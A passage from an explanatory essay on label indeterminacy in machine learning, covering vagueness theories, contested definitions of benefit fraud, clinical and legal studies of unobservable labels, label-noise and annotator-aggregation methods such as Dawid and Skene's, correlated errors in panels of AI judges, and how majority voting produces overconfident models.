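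Degree theorists allow truth to vary between 0 and 1, so a six-week report might be prompt to degree 0.4. This suggests graded labels, which many training methods can use as easily as 0s and 1s. But combining statements causes a problem. On the usual rule, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. If "the report was prompt" has degree 0.5, then so does "the report was prompt and was not prompt", which ought to be plainly false. Fine gives the example of a blob on the border between pink and red, where "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each half true. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" should then be half true, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" should be wholly false. The parts have the same degrees in both cases, so no rule that uses only the degrees can be right.

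It is also unclear where the 0.4 should come from. An obvious candidate is the annotator distribution, the share of annotators who would choose each label for a case. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that a share of answers is not a degree of truth. In their example, Zora is asked repeatedly whether various numbers are "close to 1", and she says yes to one number 70% of the time and to another 60% of the time. Both of these facts about her answers are simply true. But a degree theorist who reads her percentages as degrees of truth must give "both numbers are close to 1" a degree of 0.6 on one standard rule and 0.3 on another. The percentages are still worth recording as a description of how people respond to the numbers.

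Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also ask what happens when people have to agree on a precise cutoff for "close to 1". Nothing in the meaning of the phrase favours 3/4 over 3001/4000. They conclude that people must choose a cutoff and that doing so is rational, but that the choice is arbitrary and can be neither right nor wrong. That goes a little too far as advice to a benefit office deciding which reports count as prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a precise version of a vague term by its simplicity, its usefulness and how well it preserves clear cases. A 30-day rule is easier to remember than a 31-day rule, and a three-hour rule would make many clearly prompt reports late.

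An epistemicist and a supervaluationist could therefore adopt the same 30-day rule for the same practical reasons. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that theories of vagueness have less far-reaching implications for legal practice than people often think, and the same is probably true of labeling. The theories differ over what the office may say about a claimant who reported on day 31, because only the epistemicist thinks there is a further fact about whether she was late.

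### Open texture and contested concepts

Lawyers often deal with vague rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart, who brought 1950s philosophy of language to legal theory, called this the open texture of rules. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so officials have to use discretion when a new one falls outside the settled core.

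Hart took the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann. Fine draws roughly the same distinction, between words that have borderline cases and words that could have them. "Bald" would still be vague in a world where everyone had either a full head of hair or none. The distinction matters for labels because labelers can agree perfectly on this year's files while using a guide that is still open-textured. For example, a rule about reporting "a new job" may work well until somebody starts earning money from online videos.

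Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025, *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*). If Dworkin is right, annotators who disagree about the videos should exchange arguments before anyone counts their votes. On Hart's view, arguments may not settle the question, and whoever writes the guide then has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

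The best-known account of contested categories is W. B. Gallie's 1956 essay "Essentially Contested Concepts". It concerns concepts such as art and democracy, which people argue over endlessly but reasonably. People use these concepts to express approval of a complex achievement whose parts they weigh differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as that achievement. Each side also knows that others reject its use of the concept. Gallie adds two conditions to exclude concepts that are merely confused. The rivals must all look back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

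Fraud can be contested without being essentially contested in Gallie's sense, because it fits his description only partly. It is complex, since it can involve a false statement, knowledge, gain and loss, and officials weigh these differently. But Gallie's description applies to achievements that people value and want to keep alive, whereas "fraud" expresses condemnation of acts such as forging a payslip.

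A sceptic might say that many such disputes aren't about one concept. An auditor worried about lost money and a prosecutor worried about guilt may both say "fraud" but mean different things. One way to find out is to replace the word with two columns, "overpaid after an unreported change" and "knowingly hid a change". If they accept both columns and no disagreement remains, they were only using the word differently. If they still argue about which column should be grounds for prosecution, they disagree about punishment. Some officials are mistaken, such as one who thinks that an overpayment proves intent. Showing that official a file in which the office caused the overpayment should be enough to correct the mistake.

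Contested definitions are common in AI research too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and they judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" as one example. The counts in their appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 not defined) add up to more than 445, but they also put the contested share at about half.

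The figure is also approximate because reviewers did not always agree. Two of them independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which definition they are using and, where no consensus exists, say what the term excludes. For example, the makers of a reasoning benchmark might specify that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

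### One hundred files under three definitions

Suppose investigators have established every relevant fact in 100 benefit files. Three officials then apply their own definitions of fraud. The narrowest covers claimants who knowingly hid a change in their circumstances and were overpaid. The middle one adds claimants who were overpaid because they carelessly failed to report a change, and the broadest covers every overpayment after an unreported change.

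| What the investigators found | Files | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid; knowingly hid the change | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Overpaid; carelessly failed to report it | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Overpaid; failed to report it through no fault | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| No overpayment after an unreported change | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Files labeled 1 | | 12 | 30 | 55 | |

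Twelve files are positive on all three definitions and 45 on none. The labels of the other 43 depend entirely on the definition. A model that reproduced the narrow column perfectly would match the broad column on only 57 of the 100 files, and more investigation could not improve this because there is nothing left to find out.

An agency that used Fine's rule would enter 12 ones, 45 zeros and 43 blanks. The blanks show where the definitions differ, but if the database later turns them into zeros, the column will match the one produced by the narrow definition, and the agency will have adopted that definition without anyone deciding to.

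An averaged label can be mistaken for a probability. A careless claimant's 0.67 means that two of the three officials define fraud in a way that includes her, not that there is a two-thirds chance she committed it. Nothing about her is uncertain. If a fourth official with another broad definition joined them, her label would rise to 0.75.

List and colleagues study the general problem of combining such verdicts. Their paper, dated 20 November 2026, applies the mathematics of judgment aggregation, which was developed for courts and committees, to rival sharpenings of a word. They look for a rule that meets five conditions:

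- It works for any consistent set of verdicts.
- It accepts whatever follows logically from the statements it accepts.
- If the sharpenings agree about everything, it reproduces their verdicts.
- The result for each statement depends only on the verdicts about that statement.
- Every sharpening can make a difference in some situation.

Supervaluationism, which accepts a statement only when it is true on every sharpening, is the only rule that meets all five. For the central step of the proof, suppose that truth on one group of sharpenings is enough for a rule to accept statement A, and truth on another group is enough for it to accept B. The rule must then accept "A and B", which may be true only on the sharpenings in both groups, so truth on those must also be enough. Repeating this step leaves one core group, and the rule accepts exactly the statements that are true on every sharpening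 in it. Sharpenings outside the core would never make a difference, so the core has to include them all.

If every statement must also be either true or false, no rule meets all five conditions. Dropping the last condition leaves only what List and colleagues call a dictatorship, in which a single sharpening settles everything. They identify this with epistemicism, the view that one sharpening is correct even if nobody knows which. The result holds for any finite number of sharpenings but can fail for infinitely many. A single fraud column also lets one definition settle every case, except that the agency chose that definition itself.

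Majority voting can produce contradictory results, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Under two of the three officials' definitions, a careless claimant is a fraudster, and under two, a blameless claimant is not. Only the middle definition gives both results. Separate majority votes would therefore accept each of these statements but reject the two combined.

List and colleagues show that the contradiction disappears if the perspectives line up on one axis for every statement at issue. The three definitions line up from narrow to broad if the only question is whether each file is fraud. The majority then always agrees with the middle definition and labels 30 files positive. But the result depends on which officials vote. If two more officials joined with definitions at least as broad as the broadest of the three, that definition would become the middle of the five, and the count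 would rise to 55.

### Outcomes that nobody will ever see

In the 100 files, every fact was known but the definition was missing. Hospitals can face the reverse problem. Many patients are in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and "recovery" is clearly defined for them as following spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. But if the doctors see no chance of recovery, families often decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether he or she would have woken up.

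*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 such patients from one American medical centre. The outcome was known for the 1,026 whose life support had continued. The other 1,650 (61.7%) had died after life support was withdrawn, so their outcome under continued support could not be observed. The paper introduces the term label indeterminacy for cases where model builders have several ways of obtaining labels and no principled way to choose among them. An unobservable outcome does not by itself make a label indeterminate, because evidence from other patients might still show which method of estimating the outcome is best.

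They compared ten ways of handling the missing outcomes. Four used only the hospital's records:

- leave out the patients whose life support was withdrawn;
- leave them out, but give more weight to known patients who resembled them;
- assume that none of them would have recovered;
- give each one the outcome of the most similar known patient.

The other six models relied on a panel of 38 international experts, who had read case summaries and estimated each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Each of 1,428 patients had ratings from three experts. One model used all three ratings separately, one used their average, and one used only the most hopeful. Another used the ratings only where the experts agreed on whether the chance was above 1%. The last two used only cases where all three experts put the chance at 1% or lower, one with the extra weighting and one without.

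The ten models had nearly identical AUCs on patients with known outcomes (0.921 to 0.927), but their predictions differed sharply for patients with unknown outcomes. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold for withdrawing treatment. The model that assumed past withdrawals were correct gave 52.0% of these patients a chance of 1% or less, while the model trained on the most hopeful ratings did so for only 0.6%. For 323 of these patients (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less and another gave more than 10%.

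The models also ranked patients differently, which is more worrying than if some were just more optimistic across the board. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third according to one model and the top third according to another. One patient had a chance above 70% according to the model based on the most hopeful ratings and below 5% according to the one that copied the most similar patient's outcome. For another patient, the two models' estimates were reversed. The models disagreed more about patients with unknown outcomes than about those with known ones, so the disagreement was not just ordinary variation between models that fit the same data.

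However, the ten methods are not equally believable. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some rest on assumptions that are false in their data, and that assuming past withdrawals were correct is contradictory if the model is supposed to improve on past decisions. Among the four models that used the experts' ratings for both hopeful and hopeless patients, none put a patient below 1% when another put the same patient above 10%. A hospital that trusted the experts' ratings would therefore face much less disagreement than the headline figure indicates.

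Relying on the panel doesn't solve the original problem, because nobody can check its estimates either. Schoeffer and colleagues also had to choose how to convert the panel's ratings into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "small chance", which meant between 5% and 10%, became 10%. They write that one of the less believable methods, assuming that withdrawals were correct, is ubiquitous in biomedical research. A team that used it would see nothing wrong in its AUC. They recommend testing models on the known cases, then comparing how models trained on different labels predict the unknown ones. They also ask teams to report which assumptions they could not verify.

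Steging and Zbiegień apply the idea to law. For example, if two parties settle, nobody knows how a court would have ruled, and leaving settled cases out of the data may make the rest unrepresentative. Their experiment instead uses the European Court of Human Rights, where seven-judge Chambers decide most cases and a 17-judge Grand Chamber has the final say in a few. They treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as the truth and Chamber rulings as indeterminate, because the Grand Chamber might have decided those cases differently.

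Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the court would find a violation of the right to a fair trial. Their data contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases, and they labeled the Chamber cases in nine ways. For one case, the average prediction was 0.93 when one judge's vote for a violation was enough for a positive label, and 0.02 when training used only the unanimous Chamber cases. They examined the case and found no clear reason for the gap.

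This is weaker evidence than the hospital study because the models predicted poorly and only 34 Grand Chamber cases were available for testing. On those, the best method averaged 23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, and results varied widely between training sets. Models this unreliable might disagree about many cases whatever the labels.

The court example also differs from the hospital one in that a Chamber ruling is legally binding unless the Grand Chamber changes it, and is a matter of public record. The label is indeterminate only because the researchers wanted to predict what a higher court would have said. If they had set out to predict Chamber rulings, all 5,902 labels would have been known.

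## What label-noise methods assume

Researchers who study label noise treat a recorded label as imperfect evidence of the right answer, much as Steging and Zbiegień treated a Chamber's ruling. They assume that each case has a true label and that the recorded one sometimes differs from it, and they look for ways to train a good model anyway. Their methods could help benefit agencies, where clerks mistype dates and investigators miss forged payslips. But the methods depend on assumptions about how labels go wrong, and a contested category can violate those assumptions without any visible sign of failure.

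### The standard model

Let η(x) be the probability that a claimant with features x truly committed fraud. Let *a* be the false-positive label rate, the share of non-fraud files that carry a 1, and let *b* be the false-negative label rate, the share of fraud files that carry a 0. A file can get its 1 correctly, with probability (1 − *b*)η(x), or by mistake, with probability *a*(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives the rate of 1s in the column:

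P(label = 1 | x) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)η(x)

If *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.20 and η is 0.40, the rate of 1s in the column is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.35. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can work backwards from 0.35 to 0.40. Researchers usually assume that *a* + *b* is less than 1, so that frauds get 1s more often than other files. If the two rates added up to 1, both groups would get 1s equally often and the column would not help tell them apart.

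Noise is uniform if *a* and *b* are equal and the same for everyone. A true probability of 0.50 then stays at 0.50, and other probabilities move towards it without changing the order of the claimants. Under class-dependent noise, *a* and *b* differ, but each is still the same for everyone. Claimants keep their order, but a true probability of 0.50 no longer stays at 0.50. For example, if investigators never accuse an innocent claimant but miss 40% of frauds, a true probability of 0.60 appears as 0.36.

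Under case-dependent noise, the error rates vary with x, which can even change how cases rank by their probability of a positive label. Suppose the true rate of fraud is 0.50 among self-employed claimants and 0.40 among employees. If investigators miss 60% of the frauds in the first group and none in the second, the recorded rates are 0.20 and 0.40.

Loss correction builds the formula into training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for the gap between its predictions and the recorded labels. With loss correction, the model's output stands for η(x), the formula converts it into an expected rate of recorded 1s, and the loss penalizes the gap between that rate and the recorded labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* that if the error rates are right, then as the dataset grows, the model approaches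 the one that clean labels would have produced.

Mislabel detection instead tries to find the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to fit correctly labeled cases early in training and memorize the exceptions later, so a high early loss is a sign that a case may be mislabeled.

| Noise | What loss correction needs | What mislabel detection can find |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One error rate | Scattered errors, which stand out among similar files |
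| Class-dependent | Two error rates | Scattered errors, with allowance for one label being wrong more often |
| Case-dependent | Two error rates for every kind of case | Little, where most files of one kind have the same wrong label |

The last entry in the table is the dangerous one for a "fraud" column that should record deceit. If annotators follow a 30-day rule, they give a 1 to nearly every forgetful claimant who reports late. Those labels are wrong about deceit but consistent, so a model fits them easily and their loss is low. The correct 0 that a lenient clerk gave to one forgetful claimant would have a high loss and look suspicious.

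Noise detection also tends to remove the wrong examples from a vague category. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, warn that keeping only low-loss examples can leave out hard ones near the boundary between classes. In a vague category, these include the borderline cases, and removing them makes the category look sharper than it is.

Most work assumes class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still calls this assumption standard and says it has proved effective in practice, even where noise may vary from case to case. But showing that a method is effective requires test labels that everyone accepts as clean, and officials who disagree about whether carelessness counts as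 fraud could not agree on a clean set of fraud labels.

### Why noisy labels cannot reveal the truth

Of the 200 past claimants with identical features, 60 are labelled 1, a rate of 0.30. Perhaps exactly those 60 committed fraud, so η is 0.30 and there is no noise. Or perhaps 120 committed fraud and the office missed half of them, so η is 0.60, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.50. Both accounts predict the same rate of 1s, so records on another million such claimants would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not favour either account.

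A quantity is not identifiable when different values of it fit all possible data equally well. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with an observed positive rate of 0.70. The true probability of a positive could be 1, with 30% of labels flipped, or 0.70, with 10% of the positives and 23.3% of the negatives flipped.

If noise is class-dependent, comparing different kinds of claimants narrows the possible values of *a* and *b*. Suppose the observed rates range from 0.10 for the least suspicious kind to 0.70 for the most suspicious. Then *a* can be at most 0.10 and *b* at most 0.30, because higher values would put some true probabilities below 0 or above 1. Every pair of values within those limits still fits the observed rates.

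Cases whose true class is certain are enough to determine *a* and *b*. If the office is certain that all claimants of one kind committed fraud, and 70% of them have a 1, then *b* is 0.30. If it is certain that no claimants of another kind did, and 10% of them have a 1, then *a* is 0.10. Researchers call such cases anchor points. Often nobody knows which cases they are, so a common method is to pick the cases with the most extreme predicted probabilities and assume that their true class is certain. Li and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, but with only two classes it is equivalent to having anchor points.

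Their method chooses, from all the error rates that fit the data, those that make the true classes as clear-cut as possible. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) takes a similar approach, and states the hope that the true classes are the "cleanest" ones that fit and that many real datasets contain prototypes of each class. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs. For a vague category, it assumes from the start that as much of the uncertainty as possible comes from annotators' mistakes rather than from the category itself. In the example, it would set *a* to 0.10 and *b* to 0.30, the largest values the data allow.

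Even genuine anchor points do not help with a contested definition. Suppose caseworkers mark 90% of known forgers as frauds, 5% of claimants who reported everything on time, and 50% of careless claimants, because half the caseworkers count carelessness as fraud. The anchor points give *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10. Loss correction then assigns careless claimants a true fraud probability of (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 0.53. The right figure is 0 if fraud requires intent and 1 if carelessness is enough. The calculation is wrong under both definitions because it assumes that caseworkers mislabel careless claimants at the same rates as they mislabel forgers and punctual reporters.

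### Three labels for each file

Without clean cases, having several people label each file can also restore identification. Liu and colleagues prove that, with interchangeable annotators, three labels per case are necessary and sufficient, provided that the labels are informative and conditionally independent. For a yes-or-no category, labels are informative if fraudulent files and other files get 1s at different rates. They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a claimant committed fraud, one annotator's label doesn't help predict another's.

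Two labels per file are too few because files with the same features involve three unknowns, η, *a* and *b*. One label per file yields one observable number, the share of 1s. Two labels yield two numbers, such as the share of files with two 1s and the share with exactly one, and a third label adds the third number. Nguyen and colleagues give a different general requirement of 2*C* − 1 labels for *C* classes, which is also three labels for two classes but 19 for ten.

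Few datasets have that many labels per case, so some methods also use the labels of the most similar cases. This works if a case and its neighbours share one true label, which is least likely near a boundary. Under a 30-day rule, claimants who reported on days 30 and 31 are neighbours with different true labels.

Whether the labels are independent matters more than how many there are. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, studied images with several tags each and proved that three noisy tags are enough to estimate the noise transition matrix if two of them are independent given the true value of the third. Without this independence, three tags are not enough.

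### How Dawid and Skene's method works

The best-known method for combining several annotators' labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody had the patient's true response. Applied to a "fraud" column, the procedure runs as follows:

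1. Give each file a provisional probability of fraud, such as the share of annotators who entered a 1.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Their average is the estimated share of frauds. Then estimate each annotator's error rates, counting a file with probability 0.80 as eight-tenths of a fraud and two-tenths of a non-fraud.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate each file's probability with Bayes' rule, so that a reliable annotator's label counts for more.
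4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the procedure converges on a fraud rate of 30%. Two annotators each catch 70% of frauds and wrongly mark 20% of other files, while a third catches 90% and wrongly marks 2%. The first two enter 0 for a file and the third enters 1. If the file is a fraud, this combination of labels has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081. If it is not, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128. Weighting these by 0.30 and 0.70 gives a 73% chance of fraud, although a majority vote would give 0.

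It may seem strange that anyone can learn who is reliable without knowing a single right answer. The information comes from the way the annotators agree. If their labels are conditionally independent, the covariance between two annotators' labels (the degree to which their 1s occur together) is

π(1 − π)(1 − *a*₁ − *b*₁)(1 − *a*₂ − *b*₂)

where π is the share of files in the hidden class. Three annotators form three pairs, and comparing the three covariances shows whose labels follow the hidden class most closely. The pattern across all three annotators at once then determines π.

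### The method recovers what annotators share

The calculation uses only a table of 1s and 0s, so its output would be the same if the heading were "left-handed" instead of "fraud". Whether the hidden class is fraud therefore depends on the method's premises, and we can check each premise against two candidates for the hidden class. Suppose the office wants to measure deceit, and three annotators follow its 30-day guide apart from occasional slips.

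The method assumes that every file belongs to one true class. Any yes-or-no property satisfies this assumption, so "reported more than 30 days late" fits it just as well as "intended to deceive" does.

It also assumes that an annotator's error rates depend only on the true class. This is true for lateness, since the annotators are equally likely to mislabel any late file, but not for deceit, since they nearly always label an honest claimant as deceitful if the claimant was late and almost never do if the claimant was on time.

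Finally, it assumes conditional independence, meaning that annotators' labels are independent given the true category. Here the labels are far from independent given deceit, because the annotators all mark the same honest claimants, those who reported late. They are independent given lateness, since the only remaining differences are random slips and one annotator's slips do not predict another's.

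Lateness, unlike deceit, meets all the premises. The identification result guarantees that only one hidden class can fit, apart from swapping the names of the two classes, so the method will find lateness. With a third annotator like the two in the earlier example of 1,000 files, it would estimate the fraud rate at about 30%, three times the true rate of deceit, and each annotator's accuracy at about 99.5%.

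When annotators have different definitions, the method classes some of them as inaccurate. The three officials who labeled the 100 files under narrow, middle and broad definitions of fraud all applied their definitions perfectly. But the only hidden class that fits their labels matches the middle official's labels exactly. The method would therefore estimate that the middle official never errs, that the narrow one misses 18 of 30 frauds, and that the broad one wrongly accuses 25 of 70 honest claimants.

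With three annotators, a good fit doesn't show that their errors are independent, because the method estimates seven numbers (one fraud rate and two error rates for each annotator) from seven independent frequencies, leaving no data to test that assumption. The biostatisticians Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, studied the same model as a way to judge medical tests without a definitive diagnosis. They found that its estimates "have no basis" when independence fails, and cautioned against using it in practice. Independence often fails in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* mentions tests that measure the same biomarker, and tests that all work less well when the disease is mild. More annotators would make some checks possible, but annotators who share a rule and make independent mistakes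 in applying it would pass them.

Some extensions, such as GLAD, allow for difficult cases. GLAD sets the probability that an annotator labels a case correctly at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the easiness of the case. As β approaches zero, even the best annotator's chance of being correct falls to one half. This describes a blurred photograph well, but GLAD still assumes that each case has a right answer. It therefore treats whether six weeks is "prompt" as a very difficult question that has a right answer.

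### When language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can test independence directly with panels of AI models that act as judges, by comparing the models' answers with reference labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

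Over-use of the label "contradiction" accounted for 51% of those unanimous errors, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions. The models may use the word in a broader sense than the people who made the reference labels, or they may simply be making the same mistake. Without the reference labels, a method like Dawid and Skene's would have treated the models' agreement as strong evidence that their labels were correct.

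Adding variety to the panel has limited benefit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) offers a statistical correction for errors that only one model family shares, provided that the panel includes another family. Correcting an error common to the whole panel remains an open problem.

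### Human label variation and error

Annotators sometimes disagree because a case has more than one legitimate reading, which is called human label variation. This variation usually occurs alongside real mistakes, and the two are hard to separate. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the usual approach is circular. People infer that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement as legitimate.

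Chew and colleagues try to avoid this by modelling where the disagreement comes from. In the shared-truth version of their framework, each case *j* has one true value, μⱼ, and the labeling error of annotator *i* on occasion *t* has three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The model adds together the three sources of variation described earlier: the difficulty of the case (βⱼ), the annotator's stable tendency (ρᵢ) and situational noise (σᵢⱼₜ). The sum is a tendency to label correctly, which a curve converts into a probability. In the individual-truth version, each annotator has a personal true value, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference of interpretation. An official who thinks carelessness is fraud has a different δ for careless claimants than one who does not. If the same official overlooks a date in the file, that is still an error.

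To choose between the versions, Chew and colleagues use data in which annotators judge whether one another's labels make sense. They estimate how much these judgments vary with the case, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the particular pairing of the two people. The shared-truth version is suitable if the case matters far more than the people. Consistent differences in what people accept, or pairs who consistently side with each other, favour the individual-truths version.

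They applied this to VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators decided whether the second statement in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors varied more between cases (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). The odds of error were about nine times higher for ambiguous cases, but this result is partly circular because a case counted as ambiguous when the annotators accepted more than one label for it.

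The study then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By this measure, error rates barely varied across cases (0.05) but varied greatly across annotators (1.19). Annotators' odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower for ambiguous cases, so they tended to stand by their readings where they disagreed with others. This is the study's best evidence that some of the disagreement was not error.

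The test gave a less clear answer. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for cases, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for the people who gave the labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. However, the variance for cases was nearly as large as for judges and far larger than for pairs, and the figure for judges may simply mean that some were stricter than others. With four annotators, none of these estimates can be precise. Chew and colleagues accept that two people may side with each other because they use the same bad shortcut, so they treat the pattern as evidence, but not proof, of legitimate variation.

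The study provides little evidence about situational noise. For its two "trials," the researchers scored each original answer twice, once by its label alone and once taking the explanation into account, rather than having annotators label the same case again. Neither version of the framework can detect a misreading that all four annotators share, because the misreading would be part of μⱼ.

If legitimate variation is common, it may be better to predict the annotator distribution than a single true label. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) found that models that assume each case has a true distribution of labels often did better on real data than models that assume one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes a difficulty with such comparisons. If there really is one true label,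 scoring Dawid and Skene's method on how well it matches the annotator distribution penalizes it for finding that label.

### Plain mistakes and unstable boundaries

Noise methods work well when a right answer exists and annotators make simple mistakes in recording it. Suppose three clerks copy the starting date of a job from a payslip. The payslip has only one date on it, and the clerks are unlikely to make the same typing error. Dawid and Skene's method estimates how careful each clerk is and can outperform a majority vote. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has been "a workhorse for crowdsourcing".

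The methods can help even with fraud once an agency has settled on a definition, such as knowing concealment. The agency can then thoroughly investigate a random sample of files, estimate how often its ordinary labels are wrong, and correct for the errors. The same reasoning applies to treating rearrest as a noisy record of reoffending. In both cases, the correction depends on a standard that cannot be derived from the noisy labels.

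Even a single annotator can apply a vague category inconsistently. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, studied webcam pictures of Mount Fuji in which the mountain's visibility was labeled as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the researchers labeled a reference set in May 2025. When the same person relabeled 232 of those pictures that August, they changed 54% of the exact labels.

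That figure probably exaggerates how far the annotator's judgment of visibility had shifted. The annotator gave 161 of the pictures one of the four visibility classes both times. The May labels did not include a "bad" class for unusable pictures, so many of the other 71 may have changed because the annotator now rejected them. If all 71 count among the changes, about a third of the remaining 161 changed class. Of all 161, 94% stayed within one class of their original label, and 89% would keep the same label if the classes were merged into good (perfect or clear) and poor (cloudy or obscured).

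The student labelers in the study showed a similar pattern. They matched the reference annotator's exact class in 49.1% of votes and the good-or-poor division in 90.2%. But much of the disagreement went in a consistent direction. When the reference label was "cloudy", students chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. They seem to have drawn the boundary between the two classes in a different place. Applying Dawid and Skene's method to the students' votes would produce labels that follow the students' boundary and treat the reference annotator's labels as errors, while a method that assumed the reference labels were clean would treat the students' votes as errors.

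Bible and colleagues recommend making classes no finer than annotators can apply consistently. They also suggest asking annotators to rate visibility from 0 to 100 against fixed examples, then deriving the classes from those ratings. A later user could then move the boundary between "cloudy" and "obscured" without relabeling the images.

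## How an unclear category produces confident predictions

A model trained on the students' votes about Mount Fuji may return "obscured: 0.97" for a picture that the reference annotator would call cloudy. Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. It follows from three ordinary premises about supervised learning:

1. Training fits the model's score to P(label = 1 | features), the share of similar cases that have a 1 in the column.
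2. The column records one reading of the category.
3. Developers check the model's confidence against labels from the same column.

If all three hold, a high score means that similar cases are nearly always labeled 1, not that the case clearly belongs to the category. The usual tests cannot distinguish between the two.

When annotators make scattered mistakes, such as typing errors in a date, the mistakes partly cancel out, and a model can learn a cleaner pattern than any single annotator produced. This does not correct mistakes that every annotator shares, such as those that come from a 30-day rule. Large neural networks also tend to be too confident even about the labels they were trained on, so their predicted probabilities depart from P(label = 1 | features).

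A label column often mixes several readings of the category. Suppose an agency sends each file to one randomly chosen caseworker, and 60% of caseworkers count carelessness as fraud. About 60% of careless claimants will then be labeled 1, and a well-fitted model will give the next one a score of 0.60. The score is moderate because caseworkers disagree about what counts as fraud, though an official may mistake it for doubt about what the claimant did. The model will give careless claimants a confident score only if something removes that disagreement before training, such as a written rule or a majority vote.

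For test labels, developers could use the full range of annotators' answers and compare the model's confidence with it, as some researchers do. The argument also isn't a problem for some uses. If an agency only wants to know who will report more than 30 days late, there is no harm in its model predicting exactly that with certainty.

### How a vote turns 60% into near-certainty

Suppose that 60% of all the people who might label a careless claimant's file would enter a 1. For each file, the agency draws *n* annotators at random and keeps only the majority's answer, the voted label. The chance that this label is 1 is

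P(majority says yes) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum covers every *k* greater than half of *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators out of *n*.

| Annotators per file | Possible annotators who would say yes | Chance that the voted label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.85 |
| 101 | 60% | 0.98 |

Adding annotators makes the voted label more repeatable, but it persuades nobody. Four in ten people would still enter a 0.

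The usual training method passes this firmness on to the model. Cross-entropy loss penalizes a score of *p* by −ln *p* if the file's label is 1 and by −ln(1 − *p*) if it is 0. If a share *q* of the files with the same features have a 1, the average loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

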